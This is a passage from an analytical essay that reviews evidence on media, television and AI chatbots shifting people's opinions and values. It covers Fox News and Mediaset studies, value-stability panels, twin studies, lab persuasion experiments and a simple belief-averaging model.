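Martin and Yurukoglu also developed a method for later years, when almost every cable customer could get Fox. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, so Fox draws more viewers at 25 than at 65. Its number depended largely on when the local cable company had added it and which slots were free. Areas where Fox had a low number had not been more Republican in 1996. Satellite subscribers in those areas, who all had the same national channel numbers, didn't watch more Fox either. Among the viewers whose habits the number affected, an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox a week raised the Republican vote by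 0.3 percentage points. That is a large effect for so little television, but 2.5 minutes is an average, and a few people may have watched for hours.

Martin and Yurukoglu then used a model to simulate elections without Fox. Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. They attribute this growth in Fox's influence to a larger audience and a more conservative channel. Those changes could have increased its influence even if its effects on viewers faded steadily, so the growth doesn't by itself show that small effects accumulated.

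Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024), in *From viewers to voters*, found that Fox News moved Americans' votes, ideology and party identity to the right between 2000 and 2020. In the X study, seven weeks of the algorithm did not change which party people identified with. The studies cover different media, but they fit the slow-influence view's prediction that long exposure can change things that short exposure does not.

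### Entertainment with no argument in it

Fox viewers hear claims they could reject, but viewers of Silvio Berlusconi's private Italian network, Mediaset, heard fewer of them when it began to spread in the early 1980s, because it showed only entertainment. The network reached some areas years before others, but the whole country had it by the time Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) found that people who had received the network early were more likely to vote for his party that year, and that the difference lasted for five elections.

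Steady decay at 60 per cent a month, as in the example, cannot explain this, because a head start of a few years would have stopped mattering within months once everyone had the same channels. Early viewers might have kept watching more Mediaset than other people, so exposure never became equal. If they didn't, some effect of their viewing in the early 1980s must have lasted more than a decade.

The effect came mainly from heavy viewers, who were the very young and the elderly. People who had watched as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and Durante and colleagues think this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric. If they are right, the programmes left these children less able to judge a politician later, without having to persuade them of anything, so a medium can weaken the screening that step 1 relies on. Angelucci and De Sio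 (2023) explain the effect differently in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*. They think the legacy was more cultural than political and depends on which values and worldviews entertainment presents.

The network Globo produced nearly all of Brazil's soap operas, which showed families much smaller than real Brazilian ones. Its signal reached different areas at different times. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) found that women in areas with the signal had significantly fewer children. The effect was largest among poorer women and among women in the middle and later part of their childbearing years, which suggests that they stopped having children sooner. To check that the soap operas were responsible, rather than television in general, the researchers looked at the programmes' content and the names parents gave their children.

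These programmes could influence viewers without any character arguing for small families. A viewer could have come to admire the way the characters lived, which would be a change in what she wanted. Or she could have wanted fewer children all along and only learned from the programmes that a small family was possible and respectable.

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed the same people in rural India over three years as cable television arrived in some of their villages. In those villages, women came to accept wife-beating in fewer situations, had a weaker preference for sons and reported more autonomy. They also had fewer children, and more girls went to school. Some effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education, and rural attitudes moved much closer to urban ones. Jensen and Oster argue that the villages that got cable were not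 already changing differently from the others before it arrived.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed Jensen and Oster's data and reproduced most of the results, but found that cable had no effect on uneducated women. The effects on tolerance of violence and on autonomy weakened when they chose the survey questions for each measure on theoretical grounds. They found errors in how Jensen and Oster constructed the school enrolment figures, and they doubted that the study was large enough for reliable results. Cable probably did change some educated women's attitudes, but by less than the original study suggested.

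If cable television changed the villagers' attitudes, it did so within three years, which doesn't look like small effects adding up over decades. The change fits better with the finding that people respond most to what is new to them, since cable showed villagers a way of life that few of them had seen.

### Heavy and light viewers

By far the largest body of research on long exposure tests cultivation theory, which holds that years of television give viewers a shared outlook. *Television, Continuity, and Change* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2021) combined 3,842 results from 406 samples and found an average correlation of 0.107 between watching television and seeing the world as television shows it. An earlier analysis by Morgan and Shanahan had found a correlation of 0.09. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) found a correlation of 0.123 for social media.

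These correlations are small. Suppose we split people at the median twice, once by how much television they watch and once by some belief, such as how dangerous they think the world is. With a correlation of 0.107 and bell-shaped distributions, about 53 per cent of heavier viewers would be in the half whose belief is closer to what television shows, compared with 47 per cent of lighter viewers.

The true effect of television could be smaller or larger than that. Most cultivation studies are surveys, so they cannot easily rule out that frightened people stay at home and watch more television. Larger samples also gave smaller correlations, which often happens when researchers publish only their striking results. But light viewers live among heavy viewers, so if television has changed the outlook of a whole society, comparing the two groups will miss most of the change.

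The average correlation has stayed about the same since the 1970s, even though television has changed enormously. This is good evidence that the correlation is real, but it does not show that effects build up within a person. To show that, researchers would have to follow individuals for years and separate the effects of the television they watched at twenty from the effects of what they watch now.

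### A month of CNN

Broockman and Kalla, who found minimal effects from campaigns, also ran the best experiment on changing a long-standing media habit. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), they used television viewing records to find regular Fox News viewers and paid a randomly chosen group of them to watch CNN instead for a month. According to the journalism magazine CJR (2022), the participants reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92 per cent were Republicans. They were therefore among the people most likely to dismiss CNN as an enemy source.

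Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that researchers paid 304 people $15 an hour to watch CNN and left 459 others to their usual habits. In September 2020, the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. They learned about the subjects CNN covered, and their attitudes on those subjects became more moderate. They were 6 points more likely than the others to believe that many countries had handled the coronavirus better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by post. They did not change which party they identified with.

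When the payments stopped, most of the viewers went back to Fox, and many of the effects faded. Fox was again pushing them the other way, so the experiment cannot show how quickly the effects would have faded if these viewers had watched neither channel.

By the end of September, several of the devoted Fox viewers' opinions had changed, though their values presumably had not. At least part of what they had thought in August therefore depended on which facts Fox had been reporting. Their party identity either did not depend on Fox in this way or needed far more than 25 hours to change.

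### Choosing what already suits

Defenders of the resilience view can reply that people choose media to fit opinions they already have. Viewers who could have stayed with CNN returned to Fox, so a month of other news had not changed whatever made them prefer it. PolitiFact reports that Broockman and David Rothschild found Americans' television news habits to be more partisan and more persistent than their online ones. Broockman attributed this partly to viewers of partisan channels not wanting to watch anything else.

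This objection is strong against surveys that only compare audiences. In 2000, 37.5 per cent of Fox viewers called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2 per cent of other people. DellaVigna and Kaplan point out that Fox could have attracted Republicans, turned viewers into Republicans, or done both. The objection is much weaker against the studies of arrival dates and channel numbers, because viewers chose whether to watch Fox but not when it reached their town or which channel number it had.

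Choice and influence can also strengthen each other. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, a viewer who leans right watches some Fox, moves further right, and then wants more of it. They estimate that cable news could account for an increase in polarization about as large as the one surveys found over a decade, though that increase was fairly small. The modeled increase depends on viewers preferring news they agree with. Self-selection can therefore explain how an influence that fades quickly produces a lasting difference, since viewers renew it by continuing to watch.

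Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that a much more centrist channel would have drawn more viewers, so Fox was not only giving its audience what it wanted. People also choose media for reasons unrelated to their politics. Italians watched Mediaset to be entertained, and choosing a game show in 1983 did not indicate that they would support the network's owner eleven years later. Similarly, people who choose an AI assistant because it is good at spreadsheets have done little to choose how it influences them on anything else.

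### Votes, births and values

Most of this research did not measure values.

| Study | What it measured | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Kaplan | Republican vote, turnout | Votes |
| Martin and Yurukoglu | Republican vote | Votes |
| Ash and colleagues | Ideology, party identity, votes | Political outlook and votes |
| Durante and colleagues | Votes for Berlusconi's party, cognitive skills, civic-mindedness | Votes, abilities and an outlook close to a value |
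| La Ferrara and colleagues | Births, children's names | Behaviour |
| Jensen and Oster | Views on wife-beating and sons, autonomy, schooling, births | Attitudes close to values, and behaviour |
| Hermann and colleagues | Beliefs about society and related attitudes | Beliefs and attitudes |
| Broockman and Kalla | Knowledge, attitudes, party identity | Knowledge, attitudes and political identity |

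The Indian and Italian studies come closest to showing a change in values. The Indian study's question, whether a husband may beat his wife, is about one kind of conduct, but a woman's answer probably reflects how much she cares about equality or obedience. Civic-mindedness, the subject of the Italian study, is broader still. In both studies, though, answers could have changed for other reasons. A woman who learns from television that city people disapprove of wife-beating may give an interviewer a different answer without having changed her own view.

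None of these studies asked people to rank general goals such as security, tradition and equality before a medium arrived and again many years later. The results on voting and births show that years of exposure can affect important decisions, but a Brazilian mother who stopped at three children may have ranked family as highly as her own mother, who had six.

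## Whether values are steadier than opinions, and where they come from

To find out whether that Brazilian mother's priorities differed from her own mother's, someone would have had to ask both women how much family mattered to them compared with other goals. Psychologists usually measure such priorities using Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory and the questionnaires he based on it.

### Schwartz's circle

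Schwartz's original theory has ten basic values, which he arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values go together, and values on opposite sides pull against each other. Someone who spends an evening helping a friend move house acts on benevolence, and can't use the same evening to get ahead at work. The values fall into four groups:

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
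| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Those two groups have a personal focus, and the other two have a social one. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have found a similar structure in very different cultures, although people differ widely in how much each value matters to them.

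The usual questionnaire gives short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be successful, and asks respondents to rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract each respondent's average rating from their individual ratings. If Ines gives achievement 5 and hedonism 3, and her average is 4, her priorities are +1 and −1. If her cousin gives them 6 and 4, and his average is 5, his priorities are the same. The subtraction also means that a higher rating on one value automatically lowers the scores on the others.

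### How well people keep their places

Researchers usually measure stability by correlating people's scores on two occasions. When the same adults are questioned again after two to eight years, their scores on a given value typically correlate at between 0.5 and 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else.

Part of the shortfall is noise in the questionnaire. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 100 people complete three short versions of it in a row, and scores on any two versions correlated at 0.79 on average, though nobody's values had changed much in those few minutes. Suppose scores from the same short versions correlated at 0.6 over several years. Dividing 0.6 by 0.79 to correct for the noise gives a correlation of about 0.76. Values would then be very stable, but many people could still change. About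 77 of every 100 people who started in the top half on a value would still be there years later.

Older adults' values may be even steadier. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, a report on a long-term American study, found that stability increased with age on some of its scales. It also found trends consistent with people gradually learning to give more weight to inclusive values.

A correlation between people's earlier and later ratings doesn't reveal a change that everyone shares. If every person in a country came to rate security one point higher, they would keep their places relative to one another and the correlation would be 1. High correlations are therefore good evidence that people don't swap priorities at random, but weak evidence that nothing has influenced them all.

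### Settled views and lasting changes

Between 2006 and 2014 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, interviewed three groups of people three times each over four years. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used the respondents' answers to 183 questions and scales to test two accounts of how people's views change.

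Suppose Walter agreed in 2008 that a working mother can be as close to her children as a mother who stays at home, but disagreed in 2010. If he had really changed his mind, his 2010 answer would be the best guide to what he would say in 2012, and his 2008 answer would add nothing. But he might have had a settled view all along and given an untypical answer on one occasion. Then neither answer would be a better guide than the other, and the best guess would be their average. Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight each earlier answer deserved:

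$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \varphi\beta\, y_2 + (1-\varphi)\beta\, y_1$$

Here $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the three answers in order, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how predictable people are overall. If people have settled views, $\varphi$ is 0.5, because both earlier answers count equally. The more lasting changes they make, the closer $\varphi$ gets to 1.

One question was whether a woman pregnant after a rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave different answers in the first and second interviews. If every switch had been noise, about half the switchers, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview. But 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 as evidence of lasting change. The true number could be about twice that, because if 37 people had changed their minds for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer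 by chance, the total would also be 147. Even then, fewer than 2 per cent of the sample would have changed their minds in two years.

Kiley and Vaisey found no lasting change on about 40 per cent of the questions, and on most of the rest they estimated that less than 1 per cent of people made a lasting change. Views on gender, race, family and civil liberties were mostly settled by the time people were old enough to take the survey.

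People did make lasting changes in which party they supported, how often they went to church and whether they spent evenings in bars. Kiley and Vaisey think other people help such changes last, since someone who joins a church, for example, makes friends there. Confidence in the executive branch also changed, but mostly in the group interviewed before and after Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush, who were judging a different president the second time.

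The question closest to a value was whether children should learn to obey or to think for themselves, which sets conformity against self-direction. Some people made lasting changes to their answers on this too, and Kiley and Vaisey suggest that having children may have been the reason. If so, adults can revise a value, though perhaps because of their own experience rather than a persuasive message.

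Four years is a short time, and the method could not detect a shift that moved everyone equally. If an AI nudged all Americans equally in the same direction, the change would end up in the constant $\alpha$ and leave $\varphi$ at 0.5.

Philipp Lersch (2023) therefore followed people for longer, up to 36 years in some surveys, using 428 questions from five countries. He proposed that adults keep adapting as they take on new roles, such as parent or pensioner. For 297 of the questions, a model in which each person's views drift along their own path fitted the answers better than a model in which views are settled. But the drift was slow, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. In Kalla's trial, one open conversation with a chatbot moved people about five times as far, but Kalla measured that effect soon afterwards, while Lersch was looking for lasting change.

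Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that the two studies hardly disagree, because most people change a little on most things. Leaving out short-lived fluctuations, they divided the variation in answers to 609 questions from the same five countries into lasting differences between people and change within people during the survey. Change accounted for 9.4 per cent of this variation on the median question. That figure is more convincingly low because it also counts any drift that everyone shares.

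Change mattered most for confidence in particular leaders, satisfaction with life and people's finances, where it sometimes exceeded 20 per cent. It mattered least for religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties. Views on gender roles and free speech are attitudes, so some attitudes are steady too. Values are probably steadier than opinions about a president or a budget, but these surveys give little reason to think they are steadier than opinions about abortion.

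### The rise in support for same-sex marriage

In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 60 per cent in 2015. If adults rarely change their minds, most of this rise should have come from generational replacement, as older opponents died and younger supporters reached adulthood.

Generational replacement was too slow to explain the whole 33-point rise in support for same-sex marriage. If people become adults at 18 and die at about 80, roughly 31 per cent of the adult population is replaced in 19 years. Even if every newcomer had supported same-sex marriage and everyone who died had opposed it, support would have reached only 58 per cent. With more realistic figures, say 75 per cent support among newcomers and 15 per cent among those who died, replacement would have added about 18 points. The sociologist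 Dawn Baunach (2012) attributed roughly two-thirds of the rise between 1988 and 2010 to people changing their views and the rest to replacement.

Kiley and Vaisey's results agree, with all six of their questions on gay rights showing lasting individual change. Support for legalising marijuana was also rising quickly in those years, but they found little lasting individual change on that question and concluded that replacement was mainly responsible for the rise. They think gay rights were different because the issue was constantly in the news and leading politicians, including Obama, changed sides.

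Millions of adults therefore changed their minds permanently on a moral question that many of them cared about. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the resilience view. It fits open vigilance better, since many people had learned that a friend or relative was gay and had new evidence to consider. It is less clear whether their values changed. A man who had always believed in fairness and family might have come to see that both applied to his gay nephew. Or he might have come to care less about tradition, which would be a change in his priorities. Opinion polls can't distinguish between these explanations.

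### What twins can tell us

If values mostly come from parents, children who grow up together should have similar ones. Twin studies test this by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. If identical twins are more alike in their values, the simplest explanation is that genes contribute. With $r_I$ as the correlation between identical twins and $r_F$ as that between fraternal twins, the standard estimates are

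$$\text{heritability} = 2(r_I - r_F), \qquad \text{shared environment} = 2r_F - r_I, \qquad \text{unshared environment} = 1 - r_I$$

If identical twins correlate at 0.6 on some value and fraternal twins at 0.4, heritability is 40 per cent. The shared environment, which is everything apart from genes that makes twins alike, such as their parents' lessons, accounts for 20 per cent. The other 40 per cent comes from the unshared environment, which is everything that makes twins different, including separate friends, accidents and errors in the questionnaire.

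In *Beyond Culture and the Family*, a review of twin studies of values, Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020) found moderate heritability and a large role for the unshared environment, while the shared environment usually explained little. Political attitudes look similar in adults. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing (2005) estimated that genes accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in Americans' overall conservatism and the shared environment for 22 per cent. For party identification the figures were 14 and 41 per cent, so the family environment seems to influence people's choice of party much more than it influences their general outlook.

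In *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes Over a Life Time*, Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found no genetic influence on political attitudes between the ages of 9 and 17. Identical and fraternal twins were about equally alike, and the family's influence grew through adolescence. Among twins in their early twenties who had left home, genetic influence was sizeable, and it lasted through adult life. Fraternal twins' attitudes had become less alike, while identical twins' had stayed similar.

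This is some support for the idea that values arise from within a person. Once parents stop supervising them, young people seem to move towards views that suit their temperament. Some of what parents teach also seems to wear off, which counts against the slow-influence view if parents are its main example.

### Why heritability is not immunity

Heritability describes why people in one population differ, not how hard their traits are to change. Height is about 80 per cent heritable in rich countries, yet average height there rose by around ten centimetres in the twentieth century as diet and health improved. Tall families stayed taller than short ones while heights rose across the population.

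Values could shift in the same way. An influence that reaches all twins equally doesn't affect a twin study's estimates, because it makes no pair more alike than another. The study therefore wouldn't detect the effect of a school system that taught every child the same doctrine, or of an AI assistant that influenced everyone in the same way.

Genes can also affect values through the environment. Suppose identical twins both inherit a taste for novelty, which leads them to leave their village, meet unconventional people and read unconventional books. If those people and books then change the twins' values, the change would count as genetic in a twin study, even though persuasion may have caused much of it. An AI that adapted to each user's temperament could strengthen such effects, which would raise heritability.

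The estimates also depend on the assumption that parents and friends treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect their values. If that is wrong, the formula overstates heritability. Couples who share political views bias the estimates downward, because their fraternal twins inherit more similar tendencies than the formula allows for.

The twin studies are therefore only modest support for step 3, which says that most values do not come from persuaders. They are evidence against the idea that parents' teaching fully determines their children's values. But much of the variation in values is not shared between twins, and nobody knows how much of that comes from persuasion, experience or noise.

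### The impressionable years

In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested two hypotheses about age. One was that people gradually become more resistant to attitude change throughout life. The other was that they are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood and much less so from then on. In American election surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly between 1956 and 1980, the youngest adults' political attitudes were the least stable. Stability rose soon after that age and stayed high. The oldest people gave less consistent answers, but because of measurement error rather than real change.

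Kiley and Vaisey found a similar pattern on some questions. After the age of 30, people no longer showed lasting change in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative, or in whether they thought others could be trusted. But of the questions that showed lasting change, most showed no consistent difference by age, and on eight, older people changed more. One of the eight was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which few young adults have to think about.

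Values seem to develop even earlier. Russo and colleagues report that the largest natural changes come in adolescence, when young people form an identity and tend to give more weight to self-enhancement and openness to change. Later changes are smaller and often accompany parenthood, migration, war or a move to university.

If the period in which people grow up has a lasting effect on their values, generations should differ in their values. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, followed 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019 and found few such differences. Formative years may therefore matter more for political attitudes than for basic values, or Dutch people born decades apart may have had childhoods similar enough to give them similar values.

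Most of the evidence for stability comes from adults who grew up before conversational AI existed, so it is a poor guide to whether values will be stable in someone who has had an AI assistant since she was ten.

### Changing values on purpose

Psychologists have also tried to change values in the laboratory. Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 such experiments from 14 articles and found that many succeeded, usually with small to medium effects. Several of the reported effects were between 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations.

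In one experiment, participants ranked their values and then saw a made-up ranking attributed to their peers. They read a short essay in favour of the peers' top value and wrote about why people might hold it. Afterwards they rated that value as more important and its opposite on Schwartz's circle as less important. In another experiment, scenes from the film *Into the Wild*, about a young man who gives up his possessions and goes to live in Alaska, made universalism more important to viewers and conservation less important.

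Sharon Arieli and her colleagues found the best evidence of a lasting effect. Participants spent half an hour reading about the benefits of helping others, recalling times they had helped, and writing an essay to persuade other people that helping matters. The effect on their values was 0.53 standard deviations at first, and an experiment with a follow-up still found 0.43 four weeks later. Far more of the effect lasted than in most experiments on political opinions, perhaps because participants had largely persuaded themselves.

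One explanation for these results seriously challenges the resilience view. Gregory Maio and James Olson proposed that many values are truisms, which people absorb from those around them and have never had to defend. If nobody in Ines's family ever questioned hard work, she may have no arguments ready when somebody does. In their experiments, just asking people to list reasons for and against values such as helpfulness changed how important people thought those values were. Other researchers found that people who had first practised arguing about equality held on to it better when they read an attack on it. If values are truisms, people defend them badly until they have had to practise, whereas Mercier's theory suggests that people should guard their values closely because values guide so much of what they do.

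These experiments have clear weaknesses. Most participants were students, and most experiments tried to raise self-transcendence, which few people object to. Seven of the 25 did not measure values beforehand, and only two checked weeks or months later whether a change had lasted. A student who has just written an essay praising kindness also knows which answer the experimenter hopes for.

### Moral judgements after talking with a chatbot

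Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgments without their noticing. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated eight short scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating, and for the other four it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

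| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and even strengthened, but the further movement after the conversation was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence of strengthening. Whether the effect lasted at all is harder to establish, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle. It argued for leniency if their first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

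Ratings drift towards the middle even without persuasion. Suppose Mei rates the manager's conduct at 8. Part of that is her considered view, and part is chance, such as a bad morning with her own boss. The chance part is unlikely to recur, so her next rating will probably be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The steady average in the neutral condition doesn't rule it out, because high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up cancel out.

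Teng and colleagues saw this problem, so they split the neutral scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Immediately after the conversation, ratings had changed significantly for the scenarios the chatbot had argued about but not for either neutral group, so the immediate effect is probably real. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in the neutral condition also fell. Teng and colleagues point out that the ratings the chatbot had lowered did not change during that time, and take this as proof that the persuasion lasted.

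Teng and colleagues' result could reflect a lasting effect, or one that faded while ordinary drift took its place. Suppose two ratings start at 7.5. The chatbot lowers one to 7 straight away, and two weeks later it is 6.8. The other stays at 7.5 after a chat about cats, then drifts down to 6.8 on its own. Because both end at 6.8, the chatbot has had no lasting effect, even though the rating it lowered hardly moved after the conversation. Ruling this out would require comparing the change from the first rating to the last with the same change in neutral scenarios that had similar starting ratings, which Teng and colleagues do not report.

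The views that changed were also closer to attitudes than values. The researchers had chosen scenarios that people found moderately immoral, and the chatbot raised considerations such as motives, pressure and possible harm. Someone who becomes more lenient towards the manager may care about fairness as much as before. Judgements about how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed little and inconsistently.

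Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. Teng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants were unaware of the persuasive chatbot's influence, but the evidence is weak because the researchers don't report asking anyone whether the chatbot had tried to change their mind.

### Writing assistants

An AI can also influence people's opinions by helping them write. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Their essays and the opinions they reported afterwards leaned towards that side. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found similar effects on other social issues. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary of that work, most people did not notice the influence, warnings did not reduce it, and suggestions that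 appeared while people wrote had more effect than simply reading the same text.

This is a problem for step 1, since people seem to check a sentence less carefully when they are about to adopt it as their own. Psychologists have long known that people tend to come to believe what they have said or written. A writer who accepts a suggested phrase may later take it as evidence of what she thinks. But these studies measured opinions on particular issues, not how people rank their values.

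### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

Rahman and colleagues did measure the ranking, and their AI was not set up to promote a side. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, one after another, and asked them to advise the person concerned. One dilemma was whether to accept a better job in another city when your partner prefers to stay. After giving each piece of advice, participants completed a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire.

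AI was used only for the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots were instructed to help participants think without recommending anything or promoting any value. A fourth group read a fixed, AI-written text that set out the considerations in the dilemma.

People who had talked with an AI prioritized personal goals over social ones more than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 SD). All three models had similar effects. The shift came mainly from higher ratings of self-enhancement. Self-transcendence scores also fell, largely because the researchers subtract each person's average rating, which had gone up, and not because people reported caring much less about others.

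By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost vanished. The shift lasted only minutes, since the whole session took about half an hour. Rahman and colleagues think the conversations temporarily made some values more prominent without changing their underlying ranking. That fits the surveys, in which people's answers vary from one interview to the next and then return to normal.

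Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shift was towards personal goals because AI models reflect the individualism of the Western societies that produced most of their training data, but they did not test this. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the effect may come from extra time spent thinking. How much participants liked or trusted the AI did not predict how far they moved, so they could not have judged its influence from their impressions of it.

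A shift in priorities that lasts only minutes is more reassuring about people's values than about their decisions. Someone who talks to an AI just before deciding whether to take a job in another city, away from her partner, makes that decision while her priorities are shifted. A questionnaire a week later might show her values unchanged, but by then she may have accepted the job. Years of living apart from her partner and working with different colleagues are the kind of experience that does change what people value.

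## Whether resistance to persuasion reveals an uninfluenced baseline

Most adults' values change slowly, and brief messages from sources they distrust do little to speed up the change. Step 3 of the four-step argument is that most of these values do not come from persuaders, and step 4 is that they would be much the same without AI. Both steps are inferences from how firmly someone holds a value to how she came to hold it.

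### Three meanings of "endogenous"

A defender of step 3 might say that people's values are endogenous, meaning that they come from within the person. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses the word in almost the opposite way, calling preferences endogenous to an AI system when the system's operation produces them. It warns that an AI satisfying such preferences shapes people instead of serving them. The phrase "from within the person" can also mean three different things.

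A value may be inborn, so that a person would develop it in almost any surroundings. Caring about one's own children is a plausible example. Twin studies don't identify such values. An inborn value also need not be a good guide. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that cast doubt on values because of their evolutionary origins. If people favour relatives over strangers because ancestors who did so left more descendants, that explains the preference without justifying it.

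A value may be reflective, meaning the person reached it by thinking it through. A man who grew up eating meat and gave it up after a year of thinking about animals has such a value, even if most of his arguments came from books.

Or a value may just be settled. The person holds it firmly now, whatever its origin.

Resistance to persuasion is direct evidence only that a value is settled. If a woman listens to a good argument against loyalty and still puts loyalty first, she may have been born with that tendency, reached the view through her own reasoning, or learned it from a teacher when she was seven. Her resistance also has to come after listening to the argument, since people who ignore a message show very little about how firmly they hold their values.

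### Equal resistance, opposite cores

A simple model of belief change makes the problem precise. Suppose people average a new message with what they already think, giving each a weight. A person's position is $x$ on a scale from 0 to 100, and $w_p$ is her confidence in it. The message argues for position $m$, and $w_m$ is the weight she gives it. Her new position is

$$x' = \frac{w_p\,x + w_m\,m}{w_p + w_m}$$

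Rosa grew up in a family that revered tradition. She rates the importance of tradition at 70, with a confidence weight of 9. She hears an argument for a rating of 30 and gives it a weight of 1, so her rating moves to (9 × 70 + 1 × 30) / 10 = 66.

Now suppose Rosa had grown up among people who cared much less about tradition. She would start at 30 with the same confidence. An argument for 70 would move her to (9 × 30 + 1 × 70) / 10 = 34.

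She moves four points in both cases, so she is equally resistant. But if whatever withstands persuasion is her core, her core is close to 70 in one life and close to 30 in the other, even though her genes and the way she weighs arguments are the same in both. An observer who saw only the four-point shift could work out how confident she was, but not which family had raised her or whether she had ever thought about tradition.

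Rosa's confidence could itself have come from past persuasion. If she had started with no view and heard nine remarks in favour of 70, each with a weight of 1, she would now be at 70 with a weight of 9. An AI could have a similar effect. If she started at 30 with a weight of 1 and an assistant made nine arguments for 70, she would end up at 66 with a weight of 10. If an old friend then argued for 30, her original position, she would move only to about 63. This calculation leaves out forgetting, and in practice repeated messages usually add less than it assumes. But it shows that resistance can preserve what an AI has taught someone when other people try to change it back.

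Step 3 would follow if people had been equally resistant all their lives, because then no persuader would ever have been likely to influence them. But three-year-olds believed a puppet even after hearing that it was a big liar, and some people who went to school under the Nazis were still antisemitic sixty years later. Rosa's weight is 9 at thirty, but it could have been 1 when she was six.

### Values settled before AI

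The best reply for the resilience view is to give up step 3. An uninfluenced baseline for AI has to exclude only AI's influence. Rosa's family would have raised her to respect tradition whether or not chatbots existed, so her 70 belongs in the baseline even if she never thought about it. If she was already at 70 in 2022 and AI has since moved her to 66, her present values are four points from the baseline, and a designer could reasonably use them.

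This is a good reply, and it may be right for many people alive today. Surveys that followed adults for decades found that most of their views changed slowly. Rosa could have had the opposite core, but that doesn't weaken the reply, because the baseline is supposed to preserve the core she actually had. However, the reply holds only if her values were settled before AI arrived and nothing else about AI has changed them since, and both conditions become harder to meet with time.

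People who grow up with AI never had values from before it. yegg (2026), in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, cites Gallup figures showing that 81 per cent of Generation Z, roughly those born after 1996, use AI at least rarely. According to McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally. This wariness may make them more careful about what AI tells them, but it can't give them an earlier set of values to go back to. If people become adults at 18 and die at about 80, half of all adults in 2053 will have turned 18 after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

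Older people can also lack settled views on new questions. Nobody had a settled view in 2022 on whether a grieving son should talk every evening to a simulation of his mother. If Rosa's first reaction is 70 with a weight of only 1, the same argument that moved her four points on tradition moves her 20 points on this question. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed statement of values will fit badly with situations that AI itself creates. For example, when AI systems trade in markets, people have to reconsider what fairness requires. Rosa's respect for family is relevant to the simulation question but could support either answer, so an AI that suggests how to apply it may determine which one she reaches.

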